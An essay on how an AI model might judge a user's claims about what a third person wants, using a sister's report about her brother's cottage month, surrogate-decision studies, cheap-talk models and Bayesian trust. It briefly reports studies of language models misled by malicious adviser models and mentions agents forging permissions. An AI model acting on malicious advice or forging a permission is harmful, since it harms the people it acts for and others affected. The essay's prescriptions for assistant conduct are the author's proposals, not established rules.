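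Projection, or assuming that other people want what you want, is often reasonable. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied judgement, pointed out that your own preference is evidence about other people's, because you are a person too. Suppose 70% of people would enjoy a surprise party, but you don't know that figure. If you assume that your neighbour feels as you do, you will be right whenever both of you would enjoy one or neither of you would. For two people picked at random, that happens 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Relatives usually have more in common than two random people, so projection should be more accurate among them. Hoch argued in 1987 that projection can raise accuracy, and Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates who projected were right more often than surrogates who predicted the opposite of their own choice.

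Projection fails when people differ, and the person projecting may not notice. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions about their cottage, such as whether to buy a wood stove or replace the sofa, and agree on eight. If Ana predicts Ben's answers by repeating her own, she scores 80% without knowing anything about him in particular. She gets two wrong, say broadband and letting the place to strangers, and those are the two they would quarrel over. Her average score doesn't show that her errors fall on those questions. The decisions she brings to an assistant may well include a larger share of contested ones, since people need little help with decisions they agree on.

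The more people like an item themselves, the less accurately they estimate whether others will like it, according to *Can't find the perfect gift?* (2007), a University of Michigan release about research by Andrew Gershoff, Anirban Mukhopadhyay and Ashesh Mukherjee. A user who is thrilled with the present she has found for her brother may be a poor judge of whether he will like it.

Surrogates can also project their hopes for a patient onto the patient. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied seriously ill hospital patients whose surrogates had predicted their wishes incorrectly. In 144 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of these wrong predictions matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient preferred extending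 life or relieving pain, and 88.4% matched. With two options, many matches would occur by chance, so the 62.5% is weaker evidence of projection than it looks, but chance is a poor explanation for the 88.4%. Marks and Arkes examined only the errors, so their percentages don't show how often projection led to a correct prediction.

The two sorts of projection would lead Ana to opposite conclusions about Ben. If she projects her own taste, she will conclude that he wants August at the cottage as she does, and she won't write to the caretaker so cheerfully. If she projects what she wants for him, she may decide that he would be happier somewhere new. An assistant that hears "he'd honestly prefer a change" can't tell from those words whether the preference is Ben's.

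### Feeling sure

Between the first scenario and the last, the accuracy of the companions in Bryant's study fell from 96% to 49%, while their certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 out of 10. An assistant could learn something from which answers a person is more sure of, but "I'm about 75% sure" isn't a usable probability when the person is right only about half the time.

The surrogates in Hammami and colleagues' study were also confident, averaging 3.35 out of 4, and three quarters of them called themselves familiar or very familiar with their relative's healthcare preferences. After removing the effect of projection, the correlation between a surrogate's confidence and accuracy was 0.18, which is positive but too weak to separate good predictors from bad ones.

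Spouses were the most confident group in that study, but siblings did better on two of the measures. Siblings correctly predicted which treatment outcomes the other would find acceptable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children. Siblings' predicted rankings also matched their relative's general outlook more often. This is mildly good news for Ana, but each group had only 30 pairs, and the siblings were mostly young women, who may have found it easy to predict people much like themselves. Spouses did better in other samples. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 202 pairs in which they were more accurate than adult children, and another in which wives were more accurate than husbands. Accuracy was also higher in families with little conflict.

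Closeness therefore helps in that a wife knows more about her husband than about the average American. But among people who are all fairly close to someone, how close each one is gives only a weak indication of who knows that person best.

People also tend to overestimate how well those close to them know what they want. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), a study of chronically ill elderly patients, 87% expected their family to represent their wishes accurately, although only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with them. Actual agreement between patients and their families or doctors ranged from 59% to 88%. In *Do You Know Me?* (2006), Gershoff and Johar found that people overestimate how well friends know their personal tastes, for example in films, and more so with close friends than with less close ones. Someone who thinks his sister already knows what he wants has little reason to tell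 her. Ben may have kept quiet about August because he assumed Ana knew.

### Predicting patients without the family

If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than the most common choice does, a hospital could use that choice instead. Smucker and colleagues compared the two for four treatments in nine imagined illnesses and found that surrogates were no more accurate than the majority preference. *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (Houts, Smucker and colleagues, 2002) followed patients for two years and found that a model built on majority preferences was more accurate than surrogates who made their predictions at the same time. The model needed updating, because after two years 4 of its 27 items no longer had a clear enough majority and 5 new ones did. Every change was towards refusing treatment.

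Shalowitz and colleagues tested an even cruder rule in 2007. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. The rule uses no personal information about the patient, but it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.

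Bioethicists have proposed a fuller version, called a patient preference predictor, that would also use facts such as age and religion and perhaps the patient's medical records and online profile. It was still a proposal in 2022. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, thought that developing and testing one would be expensive enough that researchers should first find out whether anybody wanted it. The evidence from the simple rules makes it plausible that a fuller predictor would predict patients' wishes better than relatives do, but doesn't prove it.

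People's views of such a tool depend on whether it would make the decision or advise the family. Frey and colleagues asked 668 people to rank six ways of deciding for a patient. A statistical rule that would make the decision came last, and a surrogate chosen by the patient came first. Howard and colleagues asked about a predictor that would advise the family. They interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 supported using it if it made surrogates more accurate. They also cite an earlier survey in which most patients agreed, on the same condition. Howard's interviewees still wanted to control how the predictor was used, and some feared that hospitals would cite it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

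The five relatives who didn't want it said they had decided according to what was best for the patient, so a better estimate of his wishes was no use to them. A doctor who asked one of them what the patient would want might have been told what the relative thought was best for him.

An assistant can already roughly predict what people want from its general knowledge of how they behave. Most people like to be asked before someone reads their letters, for example, and many dislike being sung to in restaurants. On such matters, the assistant's guess may be about as good as the user's. But it can't predict unusual preferences this way. If a man loves being sung to, the assistant depends on someone who knows him to say so.

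### From treatment choices to everyday requests

The 68% figure comes from medical studies in which relatives had to predict a patient's answer without asking. It is relevant when Ana says "Ben won't mind", but much less so when she repeats what he told her on Sunday, because the studies don't measure mistakes of hearing or memory. Unlike the relative of a patient in a coma, Ana can also call her brother and ask.

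Researchers also choose the questions and often insist on an answer. Sulmasy's surrogates could say only yes or no. In the analysis of 2,750 pairs, people could say they were unsure, and did so in 11 to 16% of cases. Users choose when to mention someone else's wishes, and many presumably do so when they have some reason to think they know what that person wants. That would make everyday reports more accurate than the medical ones, but confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, which suggests the improvement would be modest.

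Most of the scenarios in the 2006 review were far from everyday life. More than 90% involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life. Few people have seen a parent choose whether to go on a ventilator, but Ana has watched Ben spend his summers for thirty years. The patients were also imagining their future and might have answered differently on another day, so some of the 32% of predictions that were wrong may be due to the patients rather than their relatives. However, Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and the medical facts are harder to follow. For everyday wishes, accuracy could be well above 68% on familiar matters, such as what someone likes to eat, and no better than 68% on new ones, such as whether Ben would enjoy sharing the cottage with his sister's friends.

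The relatives in these studies had almost nothing to gain from either answer, yet they were wrong about a third of the time, and their errors leaned towards treatment. Ana has already invited guests, so she has a reason to err towards "Ben is happy".

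## How self-interest and omission shape a report

Ana's interest in having the cottage could affect what she tells the assistant in three ways. She may convince herself that Ben is happy. She may know that he had reservations and leave them out. Or she may know that he objects and say that he is happy.

The assistant reads the same sentence in each case, but Ana would answer a follow-up question differently. If she believes what she wrote, she will repeat it. If she left something out, she may well supply it when asked directly. If she is lying, she has to make something up.

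### Believing what is convenient

*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people think worse of others when doing so gives them an excuse to take from those others. Students at an Argentine university earned ten tokens each and played in pairs. One player, the allocator, divided the pair's 20 tokens. At the same time, the other, the seller, chose the price at which the experimenters would buy all the tokens. A seller could accept a lower price in return for a private payment, which left the allocator worse off. Allocators then said whether they thought their own seller had taken the payment, and could win a prize for correctly guessing how many sellers had.

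Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens, and others could take only two. The sellers didn't know about these limits, so both groups of allocators should have had the same opinion of the sellers. But in an early version of the paper, based on 32 allocators, Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011) report that those who could take eight tokens took about six on average, compared with 1.5 in the other group. The allocators who could take more were also 40 percentage points more likely to believe that their seller had taken the payment.

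A difference between two groups doesn't show which group is wrong. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, compared the allocators' guesses with what the sellers had done, in both the original data and a Zurich replication with 106 allocators.

| Experiment | Guess by allocators who could take eight | Guess by allocators who could take two | Sellers who took the payment |
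|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first game | 69% | 49% | 75% |
| Argentina, second game | 64% | 48% | 66% |
| Zurich replication | 47% | 33% | 42% |

The allocators with the most to gain judged the sellers almost correctly, while those with little to gain thought too well of them. In Zurich, 55 observers with no stake in the game guessed 46%, almost the same as the allocators who could take eight. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with 118 people in Cologne and found a difference in the opposite direction. Of the allocators who could take eight tokens, 57% thought their own seller had chosen the private payment, compared with 86% of those who could take two.

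The evidence that self-interest makes people think badly of others is therefore weak. But it would suit Ana to think well of her brother Ben, by believing he is glad to let her have the cottage. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of those they deal with, and that this works against the temptation to find an excuse. In Ana's case, both motives favour the same belief, because thinking Ben is generous is both pleasant and convenient. They also cite a 2010 study by Haisley and Weber, which found that people tend to think their choices affect others more favourably than they really do. This is a reason to expect some distortion in Ana's report, but we can't tell how much, because none of these games involved predicting what a brother wants.

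People can also persuade themselves by arguing a case. Schwardmann and colleagues (2022) studied debating competitions that assigned speakers to a side at random. Arguing for a motion made speakers believe more strongly in it and made them more likely to believe factual claims that supported it. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the results held up. If Ana has spent a week telling her friends why August will work, she may be more certain about Ben than when she invited them, even though she has heard nothing new from him.

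### Not finding out

Ana can also avoid an inconvenient belief by not asking Ben. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave people a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left another person with $1, and taking $5 gave them both $5. About three quarters took the equal split.

In another version, the choosers faced the same amounts for themselves but didn't know which option was better for the other person. There was an even chance that the $6 option would also give the other person $5, so the chooser could take the larger sum without hurting anyone. They could find out for free with one click, but about 44% never did. When the choice was in fact between $6 with $1 for the other person and $5 each, only about 38% chose the equal split. The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment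 designed to rule out other explanations.

Many of the people who didn't click would presumably have been fair if they had known what was at stake. They didn't have to believe anything false or even unlikely. Similarly, Ana could truthfully write, "As far as I know, Ben has no plans for August", but she may know so little because she stopped herself from texting him. Her sentence accurately reports what she has heard, but it is poor evidence of what Ben wants, especially if asking him would have taken a minute and she had a reason not to want the answer.

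Ana may also have innocent reasons for not asking Ben. He may be on a long flight, or she may be planning a surprise party for him. The assistant learns more from her failure to ask when asking would have been easy and there was nothing to keep secret.

Sharing a decision can also make people less generous. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the same paper, describes a version in which two people decided together how to divide money with a third. The selfish division took effect only if both chose it, and each was much more likely to choose it than when deciding alone. Ana and her assistant share the work in a somewhat similar way, since she vouches for Ben and it writes to the caretaker. Ana may feel that a sensible assistant would have objected to any problem, while the assistant may assume that she has dealt with her brother.

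### Leaving things out

People on opposite sides of a quarrel tell different stories about it. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) collected accounts of times when people had been angered by someone and times when they had angered someone else. When people described angering someone, they tended to give understandable reasons for what they had done and to treat it as a single incident that was now over. When they described being angered, they tended to portray the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or senseless and the harm as continuing.

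The researchers suggest that such conflicts could arise when the injured person says nothing about several provocations and then reacts to all of them at once. The other person notices only the last one and thinks the reaction is excessive. Ana could honestly report that Ben "has never complained about August" because he has kept quiet about it for three summers.

These accounts described different incidents, so they can't show how much anyone was distorting the facts. The offences people remember committing may really have been more justified than the ones they remember suffering. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted it about equally, and significantly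 more than a control group did, mainly by leaving out facts that didn't suit their side. "Perpetrators" added mitigating circumstances and omitted facts that made the offence look serious or their own fault. "Victims" dwelt on how bad it was and played down the other person's kindnesses. The pattern appeared in all three studies, including one in which some participants were told to be as accurate as possible.

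Nobody in the experiment had done or suffered anything, so taking a side was enough to change the story. The result is also no reason for an assistant to trust the injured party more. A user who writes that her partner "never thinks about what I want" may have been treated badly and still have left out the weekend he spent driving her to see her mother.

Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, examined what people include in one-sided accounts and how writing them affects the writer. In their first experiment, 75 students read about two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. Some students then wrote to the housing office to complain about one roommate, and others recommended one to a fraternity or sorority. A control group wrote down everything they could remember about one of them. The letters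 included no more of the relevant incidents than the neutral accounts, but were one-sided because the writers left out most of the other incidents. The letter writers also added about four judgements of their own, such as calling someone a slob, while the control group added hardly any.

An assistant could check every incident in such a letter and find them all true. Ana could likewise leave out Ben's condition about the last weekend and still write only true statements: "I asked Ben about August, he said yes, and he hasn't booked anything."

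After 20 minutes of another task, the students tried to recall the original story, and both their memories and their mistakes were biased towards the letter they had written. People who tell a story selectively can therefore come to believe their own version. If Ana has already left out Ben's condition when telling two friends about her plans, it may not come to mind when she writes to the assistant. She would then not be leaving it out on purpose, and a question about it might still remind her.

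### What an interested speaker can still convey

Now suppose that Ana remembers everything Ben said and chooses her words for their effect. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much such messages can convey.

In the standard example, the truth is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, it is the share of August that Ben would willingly give up. Ana knows this share, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant aims to claim exactly that share for her, while Ana wants it to claim more, by an amount b. For each of them, the loss is the square of the gap between the share claimed and the share they prefer, so large misses count much more than small ones.

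Let b be 0.1, or about three days. If the assistant believed any exact figure Ana gave, she would add three days to the truth. If it expected this and subtracted three days, she would add six. No way of interpreting exact figures would give her a reason to report them exactly.

She can still be believed if she chooses between two vague messages, "he'd give up a little" and "he'd give up a lot". Call the dividing line between them x. After "a little", the truth could be anywhere from 0 to x, so the assistant claims the middle of that range, x/2. After "a lot", it claims (1 + x)/2. For Ana to have no reason to pick the wrong message, she must be indifferent between them when the truth is exactly x. At that point she would like x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between the two claims:

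x + b = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the dividing line is 0.3, or about nine days. The assistant claims between four and five days if Ana says "a little" and about 20 if she says "a lot". Suppose Ben would really give up six days and Ana would like nine. Saying "a little" leaves her four or five days short, but saying "a lot" would get her 11 days more than she wants. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but "a lot" is the only exaggeration available, so she truthfully says "a little".

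Ana can credibly use three messages only if b is below one twelfth, or about two and a half days. Once b reaches one quarter, or about eight days, the dividing line falls to zero, and she would say "a lot" whatever Ben wanted. The assistant would then learn nothing and would have to claim half the month.

Even at b = 0.1, the two vague messages reduce the assistant's typical error (the root mean square) from about nine days to about five and a half. "A little" narrows the truth to a range of nine days, while "a lot" leaves a range of 22. The assistant learns more from the message that gets Ana less, which fits the greater trust that courts place in statements against interest.

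Ana also loses by this arrangement. If she could commit to telling the truth, the assistant would claim exactly what Ben would give up, and she would always end up three days short of what she wanted, which is better on average than her result with the two vague messages. The model also has an outcome in which Ana's messages convey no information, even though b is small. If the assistant ignores whatever she says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and it then makes sense to ignore them.

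These results depend on several assumptions, and each of them is doubtful for a real user:

- **The assistant knows Ana's bias.** It may not know about the invited friends. If it can't distinguish users who want more than the third party would give from users who only want to get it right, it will discount what both say, and the honest ones will lose by it.
- **They talk only once.** Over several summers, events would show whether Ana had been right about Ben, and she would have a reputation to protect. This helps only if the assistant remembers what she said and finds out what happened. Someone can also be scrupulous about small things for years and then use the trust she has earned to get August.
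- **Lying costs nothing.** Ana may feel guilty, and Ben may find out. If each extra day of exaggeration costs her more than the one before, she will stop at some point, and an assistant that knows roughly where can subtract the difference. This works badly near the top of the scale, where a moderate exaggeration and a large one both come out as "the whole month". Ana's actual message said "all August".
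- **Ana knows what Ben wants.** Relatives often don't, so honest error comes on top of anything she does on purpose.

### Proof that Ana could have shown

Things change if Ana can prove what she says. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study speakers who can hide evidence but can't fake it. Both papers show that a suspicious listener may be able to work out the whole truth by treating any withheld evidence as unfavorable to the speaker.

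Suppose Ben has texted Ana the number of days he would give up, and she wants the assistant to believe the highest number possible. If she doesn't show the text, the assistant might start by assuming the average, about 15 days. But she would have shown any text that offered more than 15, so her silence means he offered no more than that. The average of the remaining cases is about eight days, and she would have shown any text that offered more than eight. The same reasoning then applies at four days, and so on, until her silence means that Ben offered nothing. Ana may as well show the text whatever it says, and the assistant learns the truth without asking.

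This inference usually fails in ordinary conversation because the listener doesn't know whether any proof exists. Ben may have answered by phone, or Ana may never have asked him. Suppose half of the users in her position have a text they could show. Some of the silent users are hiding a low number, but most have nothing to show. By the same steps as before, silence should lower the assistant's estimate only from about 15 days to about 13. If nine in ten had a text, the estimate should fall to about seven. The inference is strong only when nearly everyone could have produced proof.

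People who have proof may have other reasons for not showing it. Ana may not think to show it to a computer program, since she would never forward her brother's texts to the caretaker just to book some dates. The relevant text may also mention Ben's divorce, and finding it among several hundred messages takes effort. An assistant that is suspicious of a plain statement because it came without documents has misunderstood how people normally talk.

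A user's silence is more significant once the assistant has asked about what was left out. If the assistant asks whether Ben put his answer in writing, and Ana says he did but she would rather not share what he wrote, most innocent explanations no longer apply, though she might still be keeping his divorce private.

Proof can also be selective. Ana could forward the text in which Ben says "take August" but not the one he sent an hour later about the last weekend. The assistant can check that the first text is real, but it is still misleading. Under Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the assistant would count the missing text against her only if it knew that text existed.

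### The incentive to report convenient wishes

In Crawford and Sobel's model, b measures how far Ana's aims differ from the assistant's. If the assistant served only Ana, b would be zero, and she could tell it that Ben hates the idea without hurting her own chances. Once Ben's wishes also count, she has a reason to report them in whatever way gets her more of what she wants.

The more weight the assistant gives Ben's wishes, the less it can learn about them from Ana. Suppose Ana wants about 12 days more than Ben would willingly give up. If the assistant gives Ben a quarter of the total weight, it aims for three days fewer than she wants. That makes b equal to 0.1 again, so she can credibly use two messages. If Ben gets half the weight, the gap between her figure and the assistant's target grows to six days, and the dividing line between "a little" and "a lot" drops to three days. At five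 eighths of the weight, the gap is nearly eight days, and nothing she says about Ben is credible.

Ignoring Ben would still be worse for him. An assistant that gave him no weight would know exactly how many days he was willing to give up, and would take about ten more on average. (The average is below Ana's extra 12 because August sometimes has too few days left.) An assistant that gave him all the weight but learned nothing would claim half the month every time. That would sometimes be too little and sometimes too much, but the excess would average only about four days.

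The model also assumes that every user takes full advantage of the assistant, which is far too pessimistic. Suppose that 100 users each want to do something that affects a relative. Ninety report the relative's wishes truthfully and, for simplicity, correctly. The other ten say "she's happy with it" no matter what. If 70% of the relatives really are happy, the assistant hears 73 favourable reports and only three are false, so the few dishonest users do little damage in this example.

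The same ten users matter much more when few people would accept the plan. If only 20% of the relatives are happy with it, the assistant hears 28 favourable reports, and eight are false. A larger share of reports will therefore be false for "my sister is happy for me to sell her bike" than for "my sister is happy for me to borrow her bike", even if the two groups of users are equally honest.

Many users also have little to gain from lying to an assistant. Ana can write to the caretaker herself in two minutes, so if the assistant hesitates, it costs her almost nothing. The temptation is greater when the assistant controls something she can't easily get at, such as a booking system that accepts changes only through it, or when it can do in an hour what would take her weeks. (Software agents acting for different people can go further and forge a permission.)

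The number of users who misreport also depends partly on how assistants behave. If assistants always send the email when a user says "he's fine with it", people will learn to say it, much as they learn to tick the box saying that they have read the terms and conditions. Most of them won't feel that they are lying, because the phrase will have become a routine part of asking. An assistant will then learn very little from it about what the other person wants.

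The incentive is easiest to see when a user changes their account after the assistant questions it. Suppose Ana first writes, "Ben will be annoyed, but tell the caretaker I'm having August", and the assistant asks whether she wants to settle it with him first. A minute later she writes, "Actually, he's fine with it." She may have called him. But if she doesn't mention a call, her wish to have August is a good explanation for the new report, whether or not Ben has changed his mind. Her first message went against her own interest, so it remains the better evidence of what he wants until she says what changed.

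## How much to discount a report

The assistant can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weaker Ana's "Actually, he's fine with it" is as evidence than her earlier admission that Ben would be annoyed. To do this, it needs some idea of how often she would say each thing if it were true and if it were false.

### Ana's report in numbers

Suppose the claim is that Ben is willing to give up August, and the assistant gives it a probability of 0.5 before Ana writes. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often sisters say such things.

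If Ben is willing, Ana says so with probability 0.9. If he isn't, she may still say that he is. If she will be abroad all summer and has nothing to gain, she might make this error with probability 0.3, because she misheard him or assumed he feels as she would. If she wants the cottage herself, the probability might rise to 0.6, because she may also engage in wishful thinking, leave out inconvenient details or occasionally lie.

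Suppose there are 200 families like this one, and the brother is willing in half of them. If the sisters have nothing to gain, 90 correctly report that he is willing and 30 wrongly report it, so 75% of these reports are true. If the sisters want the cottage, 90 reports are still true but 60 are false, so only 60% are true.

Ana might instead tell the assistant that Ben wants August himself. If she wants the cottage, she may prefer not to mention this, so suppose she reports it with probability 0.3 when it is true. She would hardly ever say it if it were false, so suppose she does so with probability 0.02. Among the 200 families, that makes 30 true reports and two false ones, so the assistant's probability that Ben is unwilling rises to 30/32, or about 0.94.

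| Ana's report | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben is willing", with nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Ben is willing", when she wants the cottage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| "Ben wants August himself", when she wants the cottage | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.94 |

The last report is the strongest evidence because Ana would almost never make it when it was false, even though she often wouldn't make it when it was true. For comparison, the relatives in the medical studies were right 68% of the time, which would give a ratio of about two.

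### The same speaker, different discounts

Ana has the same motive in the last two rows of the table, but the assistant should believe one of her reports much more than the other. It should therefore judge each report separately instead of labeling her "60% reliable" and applying that to everything she says. If it used that label, it would put only 0.6 on her report that Ben wants August, and might go on treating the month as nearly open. If she mentions that Ben is allergic to dogs, the assistant should hardly discount that, because she has known it since childhood and has no reason to invent it.

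A convenient report still carries some information. Ana's claim raises the assistant's estimate of the probability that it is true from 0.5 to 0.6, because she is somewhat more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If Ben had skipped the last three Augusts and the assistant had started at 0.8, the same report would raise the estimate to about 0.86. Ignoring the report because Ana benefits would also be an error, though a smaller one than taking her at her word.

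Repeating the claim adds little. If three people each reported that Ben was willing, each with a ratio of 1.5, the ratios would multiply to about 3.4 and bring the belief to 0.77, but only if the reports were independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 2000, counts reports as independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, what one source says doesn't change the probability of what another says. Ana's second message fails this test because whatever led her to write the first one will probably lead her to write it again. Their mother's report also fails if she heard the news from Ana. A repetition is worth more if something made Ana recheck the claim, such as being asked whether Ben meant the whole month.

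An unusual wish needs stronger evidence. Suppose Ana says that Ben wants her to sell his half of the cottage furniture, and the assistant would have given that a 5% chance before she said so. If she is three times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, her report raises the chance to only about 14%. She would have to be 57 times as likely for it to reach 75%.

Unusual reports can still supply such evidence, because people seldom make them up without a reason. Suppose a user says her father loves being sung to in restaurants. Hardly anyone would say that about a father who didn't. If one father in 100 loves it, half of those fathers' daughters would mention it, and only one in 1,000 of the other fathers' daughters would wrongly say the same, the report is about 83% likely to be true. This reasoning doesn't support the claim about the furniture if Ana would keep the money,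 because that would be a reason to make the claim up.

### Learning about Ana and Ben together

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows how often Ana is wrong. Usually it doesn't, and what she says about Ben is also evidence about her reliability. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) offers a simple model. The speaker is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and says "yes" with a fixed probability, *a*, whatever the truth is.

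Let *h* be the chance that Ben is willing, *r* the chance that Ana is reliable, and *a* the chance that she says "yes" if she is unreliable. She then says "yes" with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* if Ben is willing and (1 − *r*)*a* if he is not. Setting *r* at 0.3 and *a* at 6/7 gives 0.9 and 0.6, the figures for Ana when she wants the cottage.

After she says "yes", the chance that she is reliable becomes

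*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2.

Her report therefore raises the assistant's belief that Ben is willing from 0.5 to 0.6, but lowers its trust in her from 0.3 to 0.2. A reliable speaker would have said "yes" half the time and an unreliable one six times in seven, so a "yes" is slight evidence that she is unreliable. In general, a "yes" raises trust only if the prior probability that the claim is true (*h*) is greater than the probability that an unreliable speaker would make it (*a*). If Ana had said "no", the probability that she was reliable would have risen from 0.3 to 0.6.

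People seem to revise their trust in a source by comparing its report with what they already think. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you the Earth is flat. You become very slightly more inclined to believe it, and a good deal less inclined to believe them. For evidence that people revise their trust this way, the paper cites Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model when they studied how people revise their beliefs about a claim and its sources. In economic theory, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a hearer who follows Bayes' rule but allows that the source may not be what she took it to be, so a rare signal makes her reconsider the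 source.

Real speakers are neither perfect nor random. If Ana said once that Ben was willing and once that he wasn't, though his wishes hadn't changed, the strict version of the model would classify her as unreliable and give both statements no weight. The philosopher Erik Olsson's alternative allows each speaker a range of possible accuracies, from always right to always wrong, and updates the probability of each as reports come in. It can therefore represent a sister who is usually right but sometimes wrong.

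Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), argue that an argument's content and its source's reliability should interact in determining its strength, so a hearer can't score them separately and add the scores. Suppose Ana relays Ben's answers correctly 80% of the time. If his answers match his wishes 80% of the time, her report has a likelihood ratio of just over two, and if they always match, the ratio rises to four. If she relays him correctly only 55% of the time, the same improvement in Ben's frankness raises the ratio from about 1.13 to 1.22. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) states more generally that the reporter's reliability caps what a report can convey, however clear the underlying evidence is. Even if Ana says "Ben said absolutely yes, he couldn't have been clearer," the value of her report is still limited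 by how accurately she relays the call.

### Keeping a record of Ana's accuracy

An assistant with memory could try to learn how accurate Ana's reports are. It might begin as if it had already seen her get two reports right and one wrong. If it later checks ten of her reports about Ben and finds that eight were right, its estimate becomes 10 out of 13, or 77%.

Such a record is useful only for similar claims. Ana may be good at judging which restaurants Ben likes and poor at judging what he minds, and her record when she had nothing to gain doesn't show how she reports when she does. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six language models extend trust from one subject to others. In a fictional village, two people forecast the river level for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other ten. Each then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations of other events,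 such as that a fever came from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models gave the natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them, but for spiritual explanations the difference was at most six points. Most of the models therefore didn't trust a good forecaster about everything. But being right about a river is weak evidence of being right about the cause of a fever, and an assistant that generalises this freely might take Ana's success with restaurants as a reason to believe her about August.

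Guan also varied how the better forecaster said he knew what would happen. When he said a river spirit had told him, all six models generalized less from his record to questions about natural causes than when he said he had read a marked post in the water. This suggests that an assistant could use both Ana's record and her account of how she knows, such as "he told me on Sunday".

The bigger problem is that the assistant rarely finds out whether Ana was right. If it books the cottage and hears nothing, Ben may have been happy, or he may have complained to Ana by phone or resented it silently. Suppose 30 of her 100 reports about him are wrong, but his objection reaches the assistant in only three of those cases. If it counts silence as success, it will estimate her accuracy at 97% when it is actually 70%.

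The assistant could instead judge Ana by how well her reports fit what it already believes, as the models of uncertain reliability do. *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated an agent that received ten reports about a claim, never learned the truth, and kept revising both its belief and its trust in the source. Its final beliefs were about as accurate as those of an agent whose trust stayed fixed at a moderate level. It also couldn't recognise a source that was always wrong, because it took consistent reports from a source it mildly trusted as confirmation. An assistant with no outside evidence can likewise become more confident in its rating of Ana without learning much about her.

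*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with software that estimates an adviser's usefulness without feedback on outcomes. The researchers gave six recent models tasks such as choosing a second-hand listing that wasn't a scam, while another model advised them. Malicious advice cut the models' success rate by about 41 percentage points on average, although they could tell good suggestions from bad ones when asked to rate them. The software has the model rate each suggested action without seeing the adviser's argument, then uses the rating to raise or lower trust in the adviser. It recovered about 36 points under malicious advice, but lowered success by about 17 points under good advice because the models then ignored some of it. The study used only 24 tasks, and the method depends on the model being able to judge the suggestion itself, which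 it can do by checking a listing for signs of a scam but not when the suggestion depends on what Ben wants, which it can't check.

An assistant with memory can also count one report twice. If it stores "Ben doesn't mind giving up August" as a fact and finds it again next spring, it may treat the note as support for Ana's new message. It should store who said it, when, and whether anything confirmed it. It can then check something Ana said earlier against a message from Ben that arrives in her inbox for other reasons ("thanks for the book, I'd been wanting it").

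### Giving Ben's welfare some weight

The assistant still has to combine its belief about Ben with how much he matters. Suppose that confirming August now is worth 3 units to Ana, and costs Ben 10 units if he is unwilling and nothing if he is willing. Let *p* be the chance that he is willing, and *w* the weight the assistant gives his welfare compared with Ana's. The expected value of sending the email is then

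3 − 10*w*(1 − *p*).

With equal weights, *w* is 1. When Ana has nothing to gain, her word supports *p* = 0.75, and the result is +0.5. When she wants the cottage, *p* falls to 0.60, and this drop in belief alone changes the result to −1.

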